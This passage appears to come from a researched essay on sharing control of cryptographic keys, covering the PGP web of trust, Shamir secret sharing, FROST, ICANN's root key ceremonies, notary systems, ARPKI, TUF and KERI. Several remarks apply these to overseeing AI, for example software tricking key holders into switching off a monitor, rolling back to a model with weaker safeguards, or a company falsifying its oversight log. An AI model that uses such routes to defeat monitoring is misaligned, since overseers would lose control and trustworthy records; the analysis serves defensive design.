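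Kernel.org also maintains a list of developers' keys, because the keyservers have mostly gone offline. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a developer who wants to join needs a signature from someone already on the list, so that a chain of signatures leads back to Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel and still heads it. Users are told to give Torvalds's key full trust, but under GnuPG's rule, that rating covers only keys he has signed himself. For other developers' keys, users must rate more introducers or rely on the list and the people who add keys to it by hand.

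The kernel's web of trust therefore has a recognised centre and a coordinator. It works partly because the group is small enough for members to meet at conferences, and partly because developers need to know whose code they are accepting. The list saves them from searching for keys and deciding which are current. Users of the public keyservers also met, at "key-signing parties", but a signature made there didn't usually let anyone do anything new. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (Hansen, 2019), Hansen, one of the victims of the 2019 attack, said he was very worried about people who lacked technical skills. He was not worried about the kernel developers, whom he described as technically skilled, close-knit and largely self-sufficient.

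Vouching in these projects has a limited purpose, so it offers limited protection against insiders. During an argument about the new kernel web, kernel developer tglx (2011) insisted that a signature only links a person to a key and is not "a free ticket" to an account. In the XZ attack, discovered in 2024, someone probably using a false identity spent two years becoming a maintainer of a compression tool used across Linux and then planted a back door. Having to show a passport to two people would have made this harder, but it would not have stopped a real person working for an intelligence agency.

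The arrangement is also hard to extend. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* reports that one administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, maintains all the kernel developers' keys. It describes this effort as necessary for the kernel but hard to justify for the Linux Foundation's hundreds of other projects. Kleine-König, in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, warns that many of the kernel's signatures rely on SHA-1, a fingerprint function that GnuPG no longer treats as secure. To replace these signatures, developers who met years ago may have to sign each other's keys again.

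*Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, October 2026) proposed a replacement that would let contributors prove they are real people without publishing who vouched for whom. All three authors work for organisations building it, but their criticism that the current system is neither scalable nor private is fair.

### Where the skipped work goes

The web of trust divided authority among all its users, so each of them had to meet people, compare fingerprints, sign keys, judge how careful their friends were, and keep their copies of keys up to date. Most people skipped some or all of this work, which left the decisions to Heise, the keyserver operators, the keeper of the kernel's list and, above all, GnuPG's developers. People who never choose a certificate authority rely on their browser's root list in much the same way.

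A PGP user who skipped this work could be worse off than a browser user. If Alice never rates anyone, she can't use GnuPG to tell which of two keys for Frank is real. If she ignores its warnings and uses the first key she finds, a single stranger with access to a keyserver can fool her. GnuPG later added an option called trust on first use, which accepts the first key it sees for an address and warns the user if a different one appears. The kernel guide recommends combining this with the web of trust, which it says "very few people understand". Trust on first use takes much less effort, but offers no protection if the attacker's key arrives first.

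An AI company that gives approval keys to five employees is much more like Debian than like PGP's general users. The five know each other, share a task and appear on a maintained list, although they may still approve changes without checking them. A plan that relied on thousands of customers to verify the fingerprint of a model's weights would be closer to the public web of trust. Most customers would accept whatever their software accepted, so the software's developers would become the coordinators, even if nobody intended it.

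### Was the software to blame?

The rival explanation is that vouching was never properly tested because PGP programs were so bad. Both laboratory studies support this. Ruoti and colleagues thought built-in tutorials, a simple explanation of keys and automatic invitations to recipients would help a lot. After the flooding, Neal (2019), a developer of the competing program Sequoia, rejected Hansen's view that the attacker was to blame. Neal argued that a standard meant to protect people from hostile governments needs tools that can withstand such an attack, and that the OpenPGP community should take responsibility for its failings.

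Neal is probably right about the damage in 2019, since the weakness was well known and a better program would have survived the junk. But the attack came almost ten years after Ulrich and colleagues' snapshot, so it can't explain why so few keys were connected in 2009.

The snapshot is also the best evidence that poor software wasn't the only reason the web of trust was little used. The owners of those 2.7 million keys had mostly managed to create and publish a key, which is more than most of the students in the Mailvelope test did. Yet about 88% of the keys had no valid signature linking them to another key. Some of these were duplicates or abandoned experiments, but probably not most. Poor software kept most people from using PGP at all, but most of those who did publish keys still didn't vouch for anyone.

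Better software could have made signing a key quicker, but people would still have had to meet Frank and judge whether Bob was careful. Encryption became easy for ordinary people when other programs began handling the keys for them. WhatsApp encrypts messages for more than two billion people, and its servers supply the keys. Users can compare a code to check that nobody has substituted a false key, but the app works just as well if they don't.

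Even developers who know the web of trust well are considering a more centralized alternative. Ryabitsev wrote in December 2025 that an established web of trust is hard to replace. Foxboron, a developer in the same discussion, agreed but thought that a bundle of keys signed by a central body could replace it in some cases.

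## Requiring several key holders to act together

GnuPG's software checks whether enough introducers, the people a user trusts to vouch for keys, have signed a key. Its developers could therefore lower the required number for everyone with one release. Secret sharing splits the key itself, so that a set number of holders must combine their shares to recover it. A smaller group cannot recover the key, whatever software it runs.

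The cryptographer Adi Shamir set out the method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), using the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Signing a cheque requires any three executives, so a dishonest one needs two accomplices.

### Splitting the number 7

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Two points determine a straight line, so the secret can be a line's height at x = 0. Software picks a random slope, say 3, which makes the line 7 + 3x. It then gives each holder a different point on the line. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

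| Holder (x) | 7 + 3x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, the line's value at x = 0, as 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 also get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and subtracting it twice from holder 2's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. For holders 1 and 3, the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

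One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but the secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all 11 possibilities. Each is equally likely because the slope was random, so even unlimited computing power would not help. Real systems use the same method with numbers of 70 digits or more. Requiring three holders takes a parabola, because three points determine a parabola, and higher thresholds take polynomials of higher degree.

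### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's company, three executives put their cards into a signing device, which builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir pointed out that the device contains no secrets between uses, so it doesn't need protection against inspection. But an attacker who alters the device to keep the copy can sign alone from then on. The machine that first split the key is just as dangerous, because it held the whole key too.

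A *threshold signature* lets key holders sign without assembling the full key. At least k of the n holders must take part. Each computes a piece of the signature on their own device, and their share of the key never leaves that device. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies one such method.

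FROST produces Schnorr signatures. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh random number, derives a second number (the challenge) from the message, and publishes the sum of the random number and the challenge times the key. With the shares above, the key is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share, which is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Each holder can therefore compute their part of the sum separately. Suppose holder 1 picks the random number 4, holder 2 picks 6, and the challenge is 5.

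- Holder 1 sends 4 + 5 × 20 = 104, which is 5 modulo 11.
- Holder 2 sends 6 − 5 × 2 = −4, which is 7.
- The pieces add up to 12, which is 1.

A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 10 would have published 10 + 5 × 7 = 45, which also reduces to 1. The holders therefore produced the same signature without any machine computing the key. In the first round of the real protocol, the holders exchange commitments to their random numbers. In the second, they send their pieces of the signature. Each holder uses two random numbers instead of one, which blocks an attack on signing sessions that run in parallel.

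The holders can also create the key together. Each picks a random line, for example 2 + x, 4 + 5x and 1 + 8x, and privately sends the other two the line's height at their positions. Holder 1 ends up with 3, 9 and 9, which add up to 21, or 10 modulo 11. That is the same share as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11. Nobody knows the key, 7, unless two holders pool their shares. A dishonest holder could send inconsistent shares, so practical versions add a check called verifiable secret sharing, which *Shamir Secret Sharing* describes. RFC 9591 describes only key generation by a trusted dealer and leaves joint generation to other protocols, so a company that follows only that RFC still has one machine that once held the whole key.

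Joint generation also protects against the kind of accident that ruined eMudhra. If each holder commits to a contribution before seeing the others, one properly random contribution makes the key unpredictable, even if the other machines are faulty.

Threshold signing doesn't guarantee that the holders know what they are signing. If the coordinator's software displays "update the monitor" but sends the devices the fingerprint of an instruction to switch the monitor off, three honest people will approve the wrong instruction. To prevent this, each device has to show the instruction itself and compute the fingerprint from what it shows. FROST's own coordinator, the program that collects the pieces, has less power than this software, since it can stall the signing but can't forge a signature.

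The combined signature looks like an ordinary one, so an AI company investigating a bad change couldn't tell from it which holders took part. The company could instead set its servers to require three separate signatures, which would identify the approvers, but then the servers would enforce the rule, and anyone who can change their settings could change it.

### Capture and lock-out

Suppose an attacker captures each of n holders with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds if at least k of them fall:

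P(capture) = Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. Lock-out occurs when at least n − k + 1 holders are unavailable. If each is unavailable with probability q, again independently, then:

P(lock-out) = Σ from j = n − k + 1 to n of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

When three of five key holders must act together and p = 5%, the first formula gives 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. The table uses p = 5% and q = 10%, and both rates are illustrative.

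| Approval rule | Capture | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator, no split | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The rule of three carries about one fortieth of a single administrator's risk of capture and one twelfth of the risk of lock-out. Shamir recommended this kind of middle setting, where n is 2k − 1, because the key can still be recovered if k − 1 shares are lost and stays secret even if k − 1 others are stolen.

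A captured holder can also refuse to sign, so if all five holders must sign, an attacker has a 22.6% chance of being able to block an action such as stopping a dangerous model.

Splitting control among five holders may not help if the four who join a careful administrator are much easier to bribe or hack. If each of the five has a 20% risk, the chance that at least three are compromised is 5.8%, slightly worse than the 5% risk with one administrator. The table also assumes that the holders' risks are independent, which is wrong if one event can compromise several of them at once.

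### The internet's root key

The best-known working example of a threshold protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, detect false answers. The signatures form a chain that ends at one root key. An attacker who had that key and controlled a victim's network traffic could forge the entries for .com or .nl and everything beneath them.

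ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate and its IANA department. It keeps copies at guarded sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) reports that the key sits in hardware security modules that are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. About four times a year, staff switch a module on for a few hours at a public ceremony. There, the root key signs the next three months of working keys, which the American company Verisign uses for daily signing. DigiNotar's keys, by comparison, were active at all times.

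ICANN cannot unlock a module without outside volunteers, whom it calls trusted community representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers, seven for each site, from 13 countries including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland. Seven more people hold shares for rebuilding the key after a disaster, and 12 others are reserves. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign may serve.

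Three of a site's seven officers must attend, and ICANN invites more than three in case a flight is late. Each brings a metal key that opens a safe deposit box containing a smartcard, and three cards unlock the module. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card, so the PIN adds no security. Disaster recovery is stricter and requires five of seven shares. The holders keep these shares elsewhere and must prove once a year that they still have them.

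ICANN controls everything else. The deposit boxes are in a safe on its premises, and two of its staff open the safes. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020) quotes a mailing-list reply explaining that opening each box requires both the officer's key and the ceremony administrator's key. ICANN also selects the officers, keeps the list of who holds which box, writes the script for the ceremony, and approves changes to the rules through an internal committee.

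### The lock and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff trying to upgrade the lock on one of the safes found that the safe would not open. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt stayed in place. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off the lock's defences against drilling. The organisers worried that officers who had flown in would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

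The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, planned for 23 April in Culpeper. According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, and only two of those could attend. Signing required three officers, so ICANN could not sign under normal procedure. If it failed to sign by July, resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting genuine answers, and their users would lose access to websites.

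If each of the seven officers had an independent 10% chance of being absent, too few would attend about one ceremony in 5,700. Too few could attend the forty-first because travel bans kept them all at home. Davies wrote that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency.

ICANN moved the ceremony to El Segundo and held it with its own staff. Domain Incite reported that four of El Segundo's officers had mailed their box keys to four different employees, who would stand in for them, and that the keys were wrapped in opaque material inside tamper-evident bags. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. ICANN also signed nine months of working keys instead of three, so it would not need another ceremony that year. The officer Olaf Kolkman told TechTarget that signing every quarter limits how long a stolen working key is useful.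 ICANN reduced the risk from signing further ahead by releasing the signatures three months at a time.

The officers agreed to the arrangement, and it worked. But the threshold is a weak check on ICANN itself, because the ceremony could probably have gone ahead even if the officers had refused to post their keys. Damas, one of El Segundo's officers, had expected ICANN staff to force the boxes open, possibly with a locksmith. Davies notes that ICANN had drilled the boxes of two resigning officers, and ICANN's board confirmed that the sites were "expressly designed" to allow ceremonies with staff only. By the smallest-group test, a few ICANN employees can use the root key without the officers by drilling the boxes open.

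The officers still serve a purpose, since a break-in with a drill is hard to hide. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent *undetected* access, because ICANN can replace the key if it learns that someone has accessed it. Sealed bags, cameras, outside auditors and a live broadcast all make access easier to detect. These measures probably protect well against secret misuse by two or three employees. If ICANN's management acted openly, for instance under a court order, the three-of-seven rule would draw publicity but would not let the officers stop it.

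Replacing the key is slow, however, because every resolver that checks signatures stores the public half. ICANN replaced it first in 2018 and again this autumn. It generated the new key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. ICANN found that by July, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone to plan, though ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. An emergency replacement could be faster than this 30-month process, but every resolver that had not received the new key would stop working for its users.

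### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members invented much of the technology in this field, chose a stricter rule than ICANN and had no drill. Its 2025 election used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts votes. Three election committee members each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three, so that no two could read the votes without the third.

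One trustee lost their part of the key. The association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, calls this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, names the trustee as Moti Yung, a distinguished cryptographer. Nobody could recover the result, so the association annulled the election and ran it again. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Turner reports that the association also adopted a rule requiring two of the three key parts, and clearer written procedures for the trustees.

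With the illustrative rates from the table, the new rule cuts the chance of lock-out from 27% to 2.8% but raises the chance that an attacker captures enough trustees from about 0.01% to 0.7%. This is a sensible trade for a professional association, because few people would go to much trouble to read its members' votes. The association was also lucky that its members could vote again. A company that lost the only key to its encrypted model weights might have to train the model again, and losing the key for restarting a hospital's system could do harm within hours.

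A backup of each part of the key might have prevented the mistake, even though expertise didn't. But each backup can also be stolen, so it is usually better to protect against forgetfulness by increasing n, the number of key holders, while keeping k, the number who must act together, well below n.

### Replacing a holder

Holders retire, change employers, fall out with the organisation or die. The simplest way to replace holders is for them to pass their shares to their successors, but a share is only a number, so a former holder may keep a copy. After a few such handovers, former holders could together have enough shares to sign, and no list of current holders would show it.

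Shamir's method lets the holders guard against this by moving to a new line with the same starting point, for example by jointly adding 2x to 7 + 3x. The new line, 7 + 5x, gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. Someone who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and now steals holder 2's new share, 6, computes a slope of −4, which equals 7 modulo 11, and gets a secret of 3 instead of 7. The public key stays the same, so nobody outside the group has to update anything.

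Regular refreshing also limits patient attackers. If each of five holders has a 5% risk of losing a share to a thief each year and the shares never change, the chance that a thief has the three shares needed after ten years is 32%. If the holders refresh every year, the thief has to get all three within the same year, and the chance over ten years falls to 1.2%. Refreshing can't help against people who already have enough old shares, since two points on the old line still give 7. If a quorum of former holders might have kept copies, the organisation needs a new key.

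ICANN avoids part of this problem by storing its shares on smartcards, which are hard to copy, and reissuing them from time to time. It issued new cards when it replaced two holders of disaster shares in April 2024, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

Whoever chooses replacement key holders can defeat a threshold without breaking any rule. All seven of Culpeper's current officers took up their posts in 2022 or later, and the three who started in 2022 are enough to unlock a module. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reports that ICANN appointed eight more representatives in November 2025. There is no sign that ICANN picks people for their obedience, and the names are public, so the technical community would probably notice if it did. But a coordinator that wanted a compliant quorum could get one within a year or two by replacing officers as they retire. AI companies that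 require two people to approve a change have the same problem if one manager appoints both.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's self control, the existing holders approve each newcomer. This safeguard works only while a quorum remains, and an attacker can try to break up the quorum. Under a three-of-five rule, anyone who can make three holders unavailable, for example by dismissing them, can hand control to whoever runs the emergency procedure.

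A waiting period and a public notice would make this harder, because the remaining holders could object before the new ones gain any power. Defining in advance what counts as an emergency would also make it harder. ICANN had always planned for ceremonies without its officers, but Davies concedes that the conditions for holding one "had not been well defined" before 2020. An internal ICANN committee rewrote the rules on 6 April that year, 17 days before ICANN staff used them.

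## Requiring several independent roots to agree

ICANN's officers share control of a single root key, and resolvers accept whatever it signs, even if the officers didn't consent. The alternative is to use several roots, each with its own key, staff and way of checking, and accept a fact only when enough of them confirm it, so that stealing one key isn't enough. But the software that checks the confirmations has to know which roots to count, so whoever supplies that list becomes the coordinator.

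How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can choose which roots to capture. In the earlier example, each of 100 certificate authorities (CAs) has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year. If a bank's certificate needs signatures from three CAs that the bank has named, the chance that all three are breached in the same year is one in a million. If signatures from any three of the 100 are enough, the chance that at least three are breached is about 8%. Under the web's present rule, any one CA is enough, and the chance that at least one is breached is 63%.

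### Notaries that compare keys

An attacker on a café's wireless network can show a visitor a false key for a website, but usually can't show the same key to the rest of the world. *Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) proposes using this to check keys without a certificate authority. At least five servers called notaries, in different parts of the internet, regularly connect to websites as ordinary visitors would and record the keys they receive. When a browser receives an unfamiliar key, it checks the records of several notaries. It accepts the key if enough of them have recorded that key for long enough, with one suggested threshold being three-quarters of the notaries for at least a day.

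The attacker in the café fails because the notaries sign their answers. An attacker who controls the website's own connection deceives the notaries as well as the visitor, so only the history protects the visitor. The false key is new, so a browser that demands a day's history will reject it for a day. To fake the history too, the attacker has to capture notaries. In the full design, notaries keep copies of each other's records. If a browser needs four notaries and one copy of each one's records, an attacker in the café would have to capture eight notaries. Wendlandt and colleagues did not implement the copying, partly because a single organisation ran all their notaries.

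When several roots must agree, an attacker can block approval more easily than forge it. If a browser asks five notaries about a key and needs four to agree, the attacker needs four of them to vouch for a false key, but can make the browser reject every new key, including genuine ones, by disabling two.

Running a notary took little computing power, since a three-year-old computer at half load could check 1.1 million services a day. The weak point was a "notary authority", which signed a daily list of the legitimate notaries. Someone who stole that one authority's key could publish a list of impostors and defeat the system for anyone whose connection the thief controlled.

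The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike tried to remove that coordinator. *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity* (Marlinspike, 2011) argued that the number of CAs mattered less than the fact that nobody could stop trusting a large one without losing access to many websites. Marlinspike wanted "trust agility", meaning that each user could choose whom to trust and change that choice at any time.

Convergence, which Marlinspike released that August, was a Firefox add-on that replaced the CA check with notaries chosen by the user. Willis (2011), in *Convergence*, explains that users could add or remove a notary easily and set how many had to agree. The browser sent each encrypted query through a second notary, so that one notary could identify the user and the other could identify the website. An attacker had to take control of either as many notaries as the user required or the website's connection.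 By October 2011 there were about 40 notaries, including two from the security company Qualys, which Ristic (2011) announced in *SSL Labs*.

In *Why not Convergence?* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Google's Adam Langley explained why Chrome would not adopt the system. Langley expected 99.99% of Chrome's users to keep the default notaries. Those notaries would carry nearly all the traffic, and Chrome would stop working if they failed, so Google would end up running them. Every user's browser would then send its checks to Google. Langley also said that Convergence had no good way to handle hotel networks, which block everything until the guest signs in, or companies' internal servers, which outside notaries can't reach.

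In *Convergence* (2014), a discussion that a user posting as "nobody" started on Mozilla's mailing lists, Mozilla's Daniel Veditz asked who the notaries would be and who would pay them. He thought that a notary would add little if it only confirmed seeing a valid CA certificate, and that it would be a kind of CA itself if it judged certificates on other grounds.

Convergence was probably fast enough for wide use. Bates, Pletcher and colleagues (2014), in *Forced Perspectives*, simulated it on a record of a whole university's secure web traffic. A check took as little as 108 milliseconds, and the extra network traffic was below 0.1%. But a former technology chief of the CA GlobalSign, quoted in SecurityWeek, said that notaries had little incentive to build the infrastructure. In F5's *Convergence Replacement Throwdown*, Ristic recalls that the developers lost interest, a change in Firefox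 permanently broke the add-on, and Qualys shut down the four servers it was providing. In *Merge with Convergence?*, Meisinger (2014), a Perspectives volunteer, wrote that Perspectives needed more servers too.

More money and effort could have fixed much of this. Langley's point about defaults was harder to answer, and the PGP web of trust had already run into the same problem.

### The same check, made by the CAs

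The routing attack on CAs described earlier puts a CA in the café visitor's position while the CA is checking whether an applicant controls a website. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept these announcements. If an attacker's network announces a bank's addresses, some networks will send it traffic meant for the bank, while others will still send that traffic to the bank.

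In 2018, researchers at Princeton University redirected traffic for their own websites and obtained certificates from all five of the large certificate authorities they tried. In February 2022, thieves used the same method against users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They redirected traffic for a server that supplied code to the exchange's website, got a certificate for that server, and stole about $1.9 million.

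Multi-perspective checking applies Wendlandt and colleagues' idea to the CA. The CA repeats its test from computers in several distant places and refuses the certificate if too many of them get a different answer. Let's Encrypt, a free CA, introduced this in February 2020. The Princeton group later analysed about a million of its certificates and estimated that the median website could withstand 88% of possible routing attacks, compared with 76% when the CA tests from only one place, which halves the share of attacks that succeed. The estimate includes attacks on the DNS servers that give out a website's address.

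Some attacks work against any number of viewpoints. Networks use the most specific route available, so an attacker who announces a smaller block of addresses than the real owner can attract traffic from almost everywhere. An attacker on the website's own connection also defeats every viewpoint, as in Perspectives.

In 2024 the CA/Browser Forum voted unanimously to make multi-perspective checking compulsory, on a schedule that gave CAs time to add viewpoints.

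| From | Minimum remote viewpoints | How many may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | Any number, during a trial period |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 1 |

The viewpoints must be at least 500 kilometres apart. Since March 2026, the viewpoints that agree have also had to span at least two of the internet's five address-registry regions. Under the December rule, an attacker has to fool the CA's main viewpoint and at least four others.

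This succeeded where the browser-side designs failed partly because a CA checks a website once per certificate rather than at every visit. A second's delay therefore hardly matters, and the checks don't reveal which websites people read. Hotel sign-in pages don't interfere either. The work falls on CAs, which root programmes can compel to do it, whereas Convergence depended on volunteers and on browser makers who didn't want it. Actual thefts must have helped too, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Convergence appeared in the same summer as the DigiNotar attack and still failed.

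Multi-perspective checking also left every CA with the power it already had, which made the change easy to vote for but limits what the check can do. A single CA can still forge a certificate, because it chooses and runs its own viewpoints, and someone inside its systems, like DigiNotar's intruder, can skip the check.

### Several CAs for one certificate

ARPKI, a design from 2014, makes the CAs check each other. Basin, Cremers and colleagues (2016), in *Design, Analysis, and Implementation of ARPKI*, describe a version that needs two CAs and one public log:

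1. The website's owner gets an ordinary certificate from each CA and combines them. The combined certificate names the CAs and logs that the owner trusts.
2. The owner sends it to the first CA, which checks it and forwards it to the log.
3. The log asks the other logs to confirm that the website has no certificate already, and waits for more than half of them to agree.
4. The log signs its acceptance. The second CA checks the log's work and adds a signature, then the first CA checks the second and does the same.

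A browser accepts the certificate only with all three signatures. For more security, the owner can add CAs to the chain.

Basin and colleagues proved by computer that an attacker who captures two of the three parties cannot impersonate a website that registered honestly. The proof took 78 minutes to run and several person-months to prepare. Failed attempts at the proof exposed attacks on early drafts of the design. One of these attacks worked because website owners omitted a check that browsers made. The proof covers a simplified model with one log, so it leaves out the exchange between logs in step 3.

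An attacker who captures any two CAs and one log can impersonate any website, even one that chose three different parties. The attacker writes a new certificate that names the captured CAs and shows it only to the victim. Suppose there are 100 CAs and ten logs, each with an independent 1% risk of capture per year. The chance that at least two CAs and one log are captured in the same year is then about 2.5%. This is far below the 63% chance that at least one CA is captured, but far above the one in a million that a website might expect from naming its own three parties.

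Registration took about two seconds with machines on three continents, and checking a certificate took a browser 2.25 milliseconds instead of 0.7. Three CA certificates of the most thorough kind would have cost at least $300 at 2014 prices. Collecting fresh signatures every few hours is a greater burden on the website, which needs spare CAs on its list in case one stops responding.

No major browser adopted ARPKI. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it to be secure, whereas Certificate Transparency was designed to be easy to deploy. They hoped ARPKI would spread as part of SCION, a new internet architecture developed at ETH Zurich.

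### Regions with their own roots

SCION groups networks into isolation domains, which may cover a country or an industry. Each domain lists its own roots in a file described in *SCION Control Plane PKI* (Hitz, 2026), and no root has to be accepted worldwide. These roots certify networks and the routes they announce, not websites.

The region's founding members write the first file. To change it, the voting members sign a new version, which the region's equipment accepts only if it has enough valid votes under the previous version's rules. Each version therefore sets who may vote on the next, an arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder called self control. Routine renewals and changes to the voting rules use separate keys, so members can keep the more powerful keys, those for rule changes, offline. If too many voters lose their keys, everyone has to install a new starting file obtained by some other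 means. *SCION CP-PKI* (de Kater, 2026) calls this a trust reset, and whoever distributes the new file can bypass the vote.

The vote protects the list of roots, but any one root on the list can still certify a false network in its region. Limiting the damage to that region improves on the web, but it doesn't help people whose threat comes from within their own region. Marlinspike made this objection to geographical limits in 2011, noting that confining the Chinese government to Chinese websites would not be much of a victory.

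SCION requires network operators to install new equipment, and its specification is not an internet standard. SCION has done best among Swiss banks, a closed group with a strong reason to pay for it. They use it to reach their payment system over the Secure Swiss Finance Network, which Switzerland's central bank (SNB) describes in its note *A secure network for financial infrastructure* (2026). In October 2026 Anapaya, a company that grew out of ETH, launched a SCION product that hides companies' applications from unauthorised users, according to Netzwoche's *Anapaya lanciert SCION-Lösung für sicheren Unternehmenszugriff* (2026).

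### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework, which academics and Tor developers published in 2010, is designed on the assumption that somebody will eventually steal a key. It protects software updates by limiting each key to a narrow role.

| Key | What it signs | What a thief could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of the other keys | Replace all the others |
| Targets | Fingerprints of approved files | Nothing, without a matching snapshot |
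| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists belong together | Nothing, without a matching timestamp |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of the latest snapshot | Hide new updates for a while |

To install malicious software, an attacker needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, or enough root keys to replace them. The snapshot and timestamp keys are often on the same server, where software uses them automatically, so stealing all three usually takes two break-ins. The targets key can stay offline, and several people can share control of the root under a rule that k of the n keyholders must sign. After a theft, the root holders name new keys and users' software switches to them by itself.

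The project that publishes the software picks the key holders and ships the first root list with the program. Updates are barely slower, but they stop if the holders don't sign a new list before the old one expires. Sigstore distributes its own keys this way and requires signatures from three of its five root holders. Carmakers use a variant called Uptane. Docker, which distributes packaged software, offered a version for years but began retiring it in 2025 because very few people used it.

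The timestamp matters for an AI company because an attacker who can't get new weights approved could bring back an old model that has a genuine signature but weaker safeguards. A server that also requires a recent timestamp would reject that model.

### KERI and the choice of witnesses

All these designs rely on somebody to say which key belongs to whom. Hardman rightly argues that transparency logs redistribute trust in administrators without ending it, but this leaves out that the added administrators must cooperate to keep a forgery secret.

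Hardman advocates a different system, KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), which leaves keys with their owners. The owner's software creates a key pair and derives an identifier from the public key, so anyone can confirm that the two match without asking an authority. The owner records later changes in a signed log. Along with each key, the owner publishes a fingerprint of the next key and keeps that next key offline. Someone who steals the current key can sign with it but can't replace it, because the replacement has to match the fingerprint. The owner can regain control by switching to the next key. If the thief has both keys, the owner has to abandon the identifier and start again.

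Owners also choose *witnesses*, servers that store each log entry and sign a receipt for it. An entry counts once enough witnesses have signed. Anyone relying on the log should run a *watcher*, a program that asks several witnesses for the latest entry and compares their answers. Two conflicting entries with the owner's signature prove cheating. This resembles how witnesses co-sign transparency logs, except that here the owner picks the witnesses.

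Someone has to run the witnesses and keep enough of them online. Hardman concedes that the tools are young and that the law has not yet adapted to them. Early uses include an international standard for digital company identifiers and a project for verifying phone calls, which began in October 2025 with twenty companies.

If the owner is honest, choosing witnesses need not recreate a coordinator. A captured witness endangers only the identifiers that use it, and it can't vouch for anyone. Someone who steals only the current key can't appoint new witnesses, because the witness list changes only when the keys do. But most owners would probably accept whatever witnesses their software supplier offered, as Langley expected of Chrome's users, and the supplier could then stall all those owners at once.

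Linking identifiers to names requires a coordinator more directly. A KERI identifier is a long string of characters, and a bank's customers still need someone to tell them which string is the bank's. Hardman accepts that trust in administrators shifts to facts like this rather than disappearing. For the digital company identifiers, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation approves the organisations that issue credentials, which is much the same job as running a root programme.

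Hardman cites a 2025 ETH Zurich master's thesis that proved the witnesses' agreement reliable, but only for an honest owner. A dishonest owner can appoint accomplices as witnesses. Protection then depends entirely on the watchers, who can be misled if the witnesses they ask all give the same false answer.

An AI company that logged its weights, instructions and monitor settings this way would own the log used to oversee it. If it also picked all the witnesses, it could show one history to its auditors and another to its customers without outside help. Under the earlier seven-of-ten rule, it would need four accomplices to do this, so outsiders would have to choose at least seven of the ten witnesses.

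## When separate key holders fail together

A threshold protects against capture only to the extent that its key holders are separate. The earlier table put the risk of capture under a three-of-five rule at 0.12%, assuming that each holder had a 5% risk and that the five risks were independent. A *common-cause failure* is one event that defeats several supposedly separate holders at once. Even an unlikely one can add more risk than the 0.12% from independent failures.

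### Adding a shared event

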